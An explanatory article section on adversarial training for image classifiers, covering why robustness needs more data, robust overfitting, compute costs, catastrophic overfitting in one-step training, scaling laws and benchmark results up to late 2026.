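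Two papers from 2026 make smaller claims. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that training images close to the decision boundary contribute little to robustness. Weakening the perturbations of these images to a tenth of the usual strength hardly changed robust accuracy but raised clean accuracy. Their method, RAAT, combines weaker perturbations with a penalty that makes predictions change more smoothly between perturbed images. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10 network, RAAT reached 87.54% clean accuracy and 51.76% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 87.49% and 50.96% for PGD training. The same network reaches 96.0% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so nearly all of the gap in clean accuracy remained. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports larger gains in robustness for a small network, with a modest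 loss of clean accuracy.

### Why robustness needs more examples

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that a classifier can need far more data to become robust than to become accurate. In their model, the features are normally distributed around opposite means for the two classes. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average as its weights $w$. If $\mu$ is the mean for the class labelled 1 and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each feature, the robust accuracy is

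$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|}{\sigma\,\|w\|_2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives the clean accuracy.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of 1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 5. After a single training example, the noise in each weight is five times as large as the signal. The noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up the features, so clean accuracy is above 99.99%. But an adversary with $\varepsilon=0.5$ can exploit every weight, including those with the wrong sign, so robust accuracy is almost zero. Robust accuracy rises to about 30% with four training examples and to more than 99% with ten, because averaging reduces the noise.

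Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning algorithm can avoid this difference. When one example is enough for clean accuracy, the number needed for robustness grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of features. This conflict disappears with enough data, unlike the one in Tsipras and colleagues' model. People don't need to label the extra examples, because a classifier that is accurate on clean data can do it. In the theory behind RAAT, Wang and colleagues prove that unlabelled examples can make up the difference if their number is proportional to that square root. Kumano's transformers also require more examples in the prompt for robust predictions than for ordinary ones.

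### Robust overfitting and generated images

Training for longer can reduce robustness on new images. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter reported in 2020 that robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first reduction in the learning rate and then declines, while the loss on perturbed training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. Stopping at the peak gave plain PGD training about the same robustness as newer methods such as TRADES, so some of the apparent progress had come from differences in when researchers stopped training.

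Another remedy is to give the network so many images that it can't memorize them. In 2025 Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with 50 million extra images from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. With only the real images, one network had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD. When 90% of the training images were generated, these figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8%. The researchers didn't stop training early.

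These results support the view that much of the loss in accuracy comes from a shortage of data. In TRADES, a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on stable predictions, which should raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. With the generated images, raising $\beta$ from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, but it also lowered robust accuracy from 71.2% to 70.7%. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that more training images reduced both clean and robust error on three image datasets.

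Generated images imitate the original collection, so training on them helps a network learn that distribution more precisely. This is no reason to expect the network to be robust to photographs from a different source.

### Counting the passes

Training on a batch of images takes a forward pass through the network to get the predictions and a backward pass to get the gradients. Calculating gradients for the weights takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so an ordinary training step takes about as much as three forward passes. An attack needs only the gradient for the image, which takes about as much computation as one forward pass. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted the computation needed for a TRADES step with a ten-step attack.

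| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Ten attack steps, forwards and backwards | 20 |
| Predictions for the clean images, used by the attack | 1 |
| Predictions for clean and perturbed images, used by the loss | 2 |
| Gradients for the weights, from both sets of images | 4 |
| **Total** | **27** |

A robust training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. With $k$ attack steps, it takes $2k+7$ passes. Larger uncertainty sets can require more. If a developer trains against the worst of three kinds of attack, with ten steps for each, the searches alone take 60 passes, and the whole step takes about 22 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

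### Cheaper searches and their sudden failure

In 2019 Ali Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which computes the gradients for the weights and the image in the same backward pass. The program uses each batch several times in a row, updating both the weights and the perturbation each time and starting each repetition from the last perturbation. If it repeats every batch eight times but goes through the data only an eighth as often, it needs about as much computation as ordinary training. But the weights change during the search, so the perturbation never comes from a full attack on one fixed network.

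Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020 that training with the one-step FGSM attack works far better than earlier results had suggested if each attack starts at a random point in the ball. But one-step training can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network's accuracy under stronger attacks suddenly drops to nearly zero while its accuracy on clean inputs and under FGSM remains high.

FGSM takes one step of full length because it assumes that the loss keeps rising in the direction of the gradient. Training can make this assumption false. Suppose that moving every pixel value by $t$ brightness levels in that direction raises the loss by

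$$2t-\tfrac14t^2.$$

The slope at the start is positive, so FGSM moves the full 8 levels, where the loss has increased by 16 − 16 = 0. A move of 4 levels would have raised it by 4. The network looks perfectly robust to the attack used in training, so training does not correct the weakness. Training itself produces this form of gradient masking, which probably explains why Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained network had an accuracy of 95% under FGSM and zero under PGD.

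The table shows percent accuracy under AutoAttack at several radii for four kinds of one-step training on CIFAR-10, as reported in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025). The radii are measured in brightness levels. N-FGSM adds more noise before the step, while $\ell^p$-FGSM changes the shape of the step and adds no noise.

| Radius | FGSM | Random start | N-FGSM | $\ell^p$-FGSM |
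|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 73.1 | 76.1 |
| 4 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 59.8 | 62.1 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 41.7 | 42.4 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.5 | 25.9 |

At a radius of 8, the network trained with plain FGSM had the highest clean accuracy of the four, 84.9%, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have chosen the worst network. A random start only delays the collapse to a larger radius. The measured accuracy also depends on the attack used in testing. The 42.4% for $\ell^p$-FGSM would have been 51.3% under 50 steps of PGD.

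The best one-step methods now come close to multi-step training. In one comparison in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the leading one-step method reached 22.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, while ten-step PGD training reached 23.8%. In the most difficult setting, the figures were 3.5% and 4.1%.

### How robustness grows with scale

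Since cheaper searches do not raise the highest robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more computation could. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images and fitted a scaling law, which predicts the loss from the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training images $D$:

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and $E$ is the loss that remains however large they become. In their version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The fitted law accurately predicted the results for two sets of generated images left out of the fitting. It also implied that network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate when the images are good.

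By this rule, the network that held the previous record was too large for its amount of training. With the same computation, a network less than a third its size reached 71.6% under AutoAttack, about one point more than that record. The paper's largest run used 500 million training samples, drawn mainly from 300 million different generated images, and took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The resulting network's robust accuracy of 73.71% was the 2024 record, and its clean accuracy was 93.68%.

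They estimate that matching human performance, about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, even with an unlimited supply of perfect training images. That is about a billion times as many as their record run used, and would occupy 25,000 H100 processors for some 3,000 years. The exact number is very uncertain because they extrapolated far beyond any network they trained and studied only one family of architectures on one dataset. It is more certain that, with these methods, each further gain requires a much larger increase in computation.

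### Attacked images that no longer fit their label

The scaling law also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can process images, tried to classify the attacked versions.

If people and GPT-4 classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.5% (on average) and 85.3%, respectively. The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants gave its original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class. For example, one picture labelled "horse" no longer looked like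 a horse to people after the attack. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5% and the estimate for people was 96.5%.

The match between the predicted ceiling and human accuracy is suggestive, but the study was small and its participants were not independent. They also misclassified some of the images before the attack, so the perturbations did not cause all of their errors. The estimate of human accuracy may still be too high, because AutoAttack searched for images that fool the network, not people.

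Even so, the invalid images show a problem with the uncertainty set. Adversarial training assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball, but for some images it changes. The usual ball thus includes some changes that turn one object into another, although it excludes most ordinary changes to a photograph. This also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument, because an image that people would call a dog may lie within 8 brightness levels of a horse even when photographs of horses and dogs are far apart. Preliminary results indicate that attacks during training also create invalid images, and if so, the network learns some wrong labels.

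### The best results by late 2026

Bartoldson and colleagues' network still ranked first on CIFAR-10 in an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gave the same ranking in June. Wu and colleagues report a higher robust accuracy for a large vision transformer trained for 10,000 passes of 50,000 images each, five times their usual length. A brief search found no higher reliable figure for CIFAR-10 by October 2026. The table gives accuracy in percent for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

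| Test | Network | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | First on RobustBench | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues' transformer | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | First on RobustBench | 75.22 | 42.67 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues' transformer | 82.45 | 44.07 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust in Bunzel's comparison | 78.80 | 62.12 |

The transformer's results come from its developers, and the highest figure on a leaderboard is not always reliable. MeanSparse, a method that modifies a robust network after training, appeared to reach 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack. Attacks adapted to the modification lowered the CIFAR-10 figure to 73.10% and, according to RobustBench, the CIFAR-100 figure to 42.25%. Both are below the figures for the leading networks. Bunzel uses the higher MeanSparse figures and therefore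 names MeanSparse networks as the most robust. The ImageNet leader in the table is also a MeanSparse network, so its reported robust accuracy may be too high.
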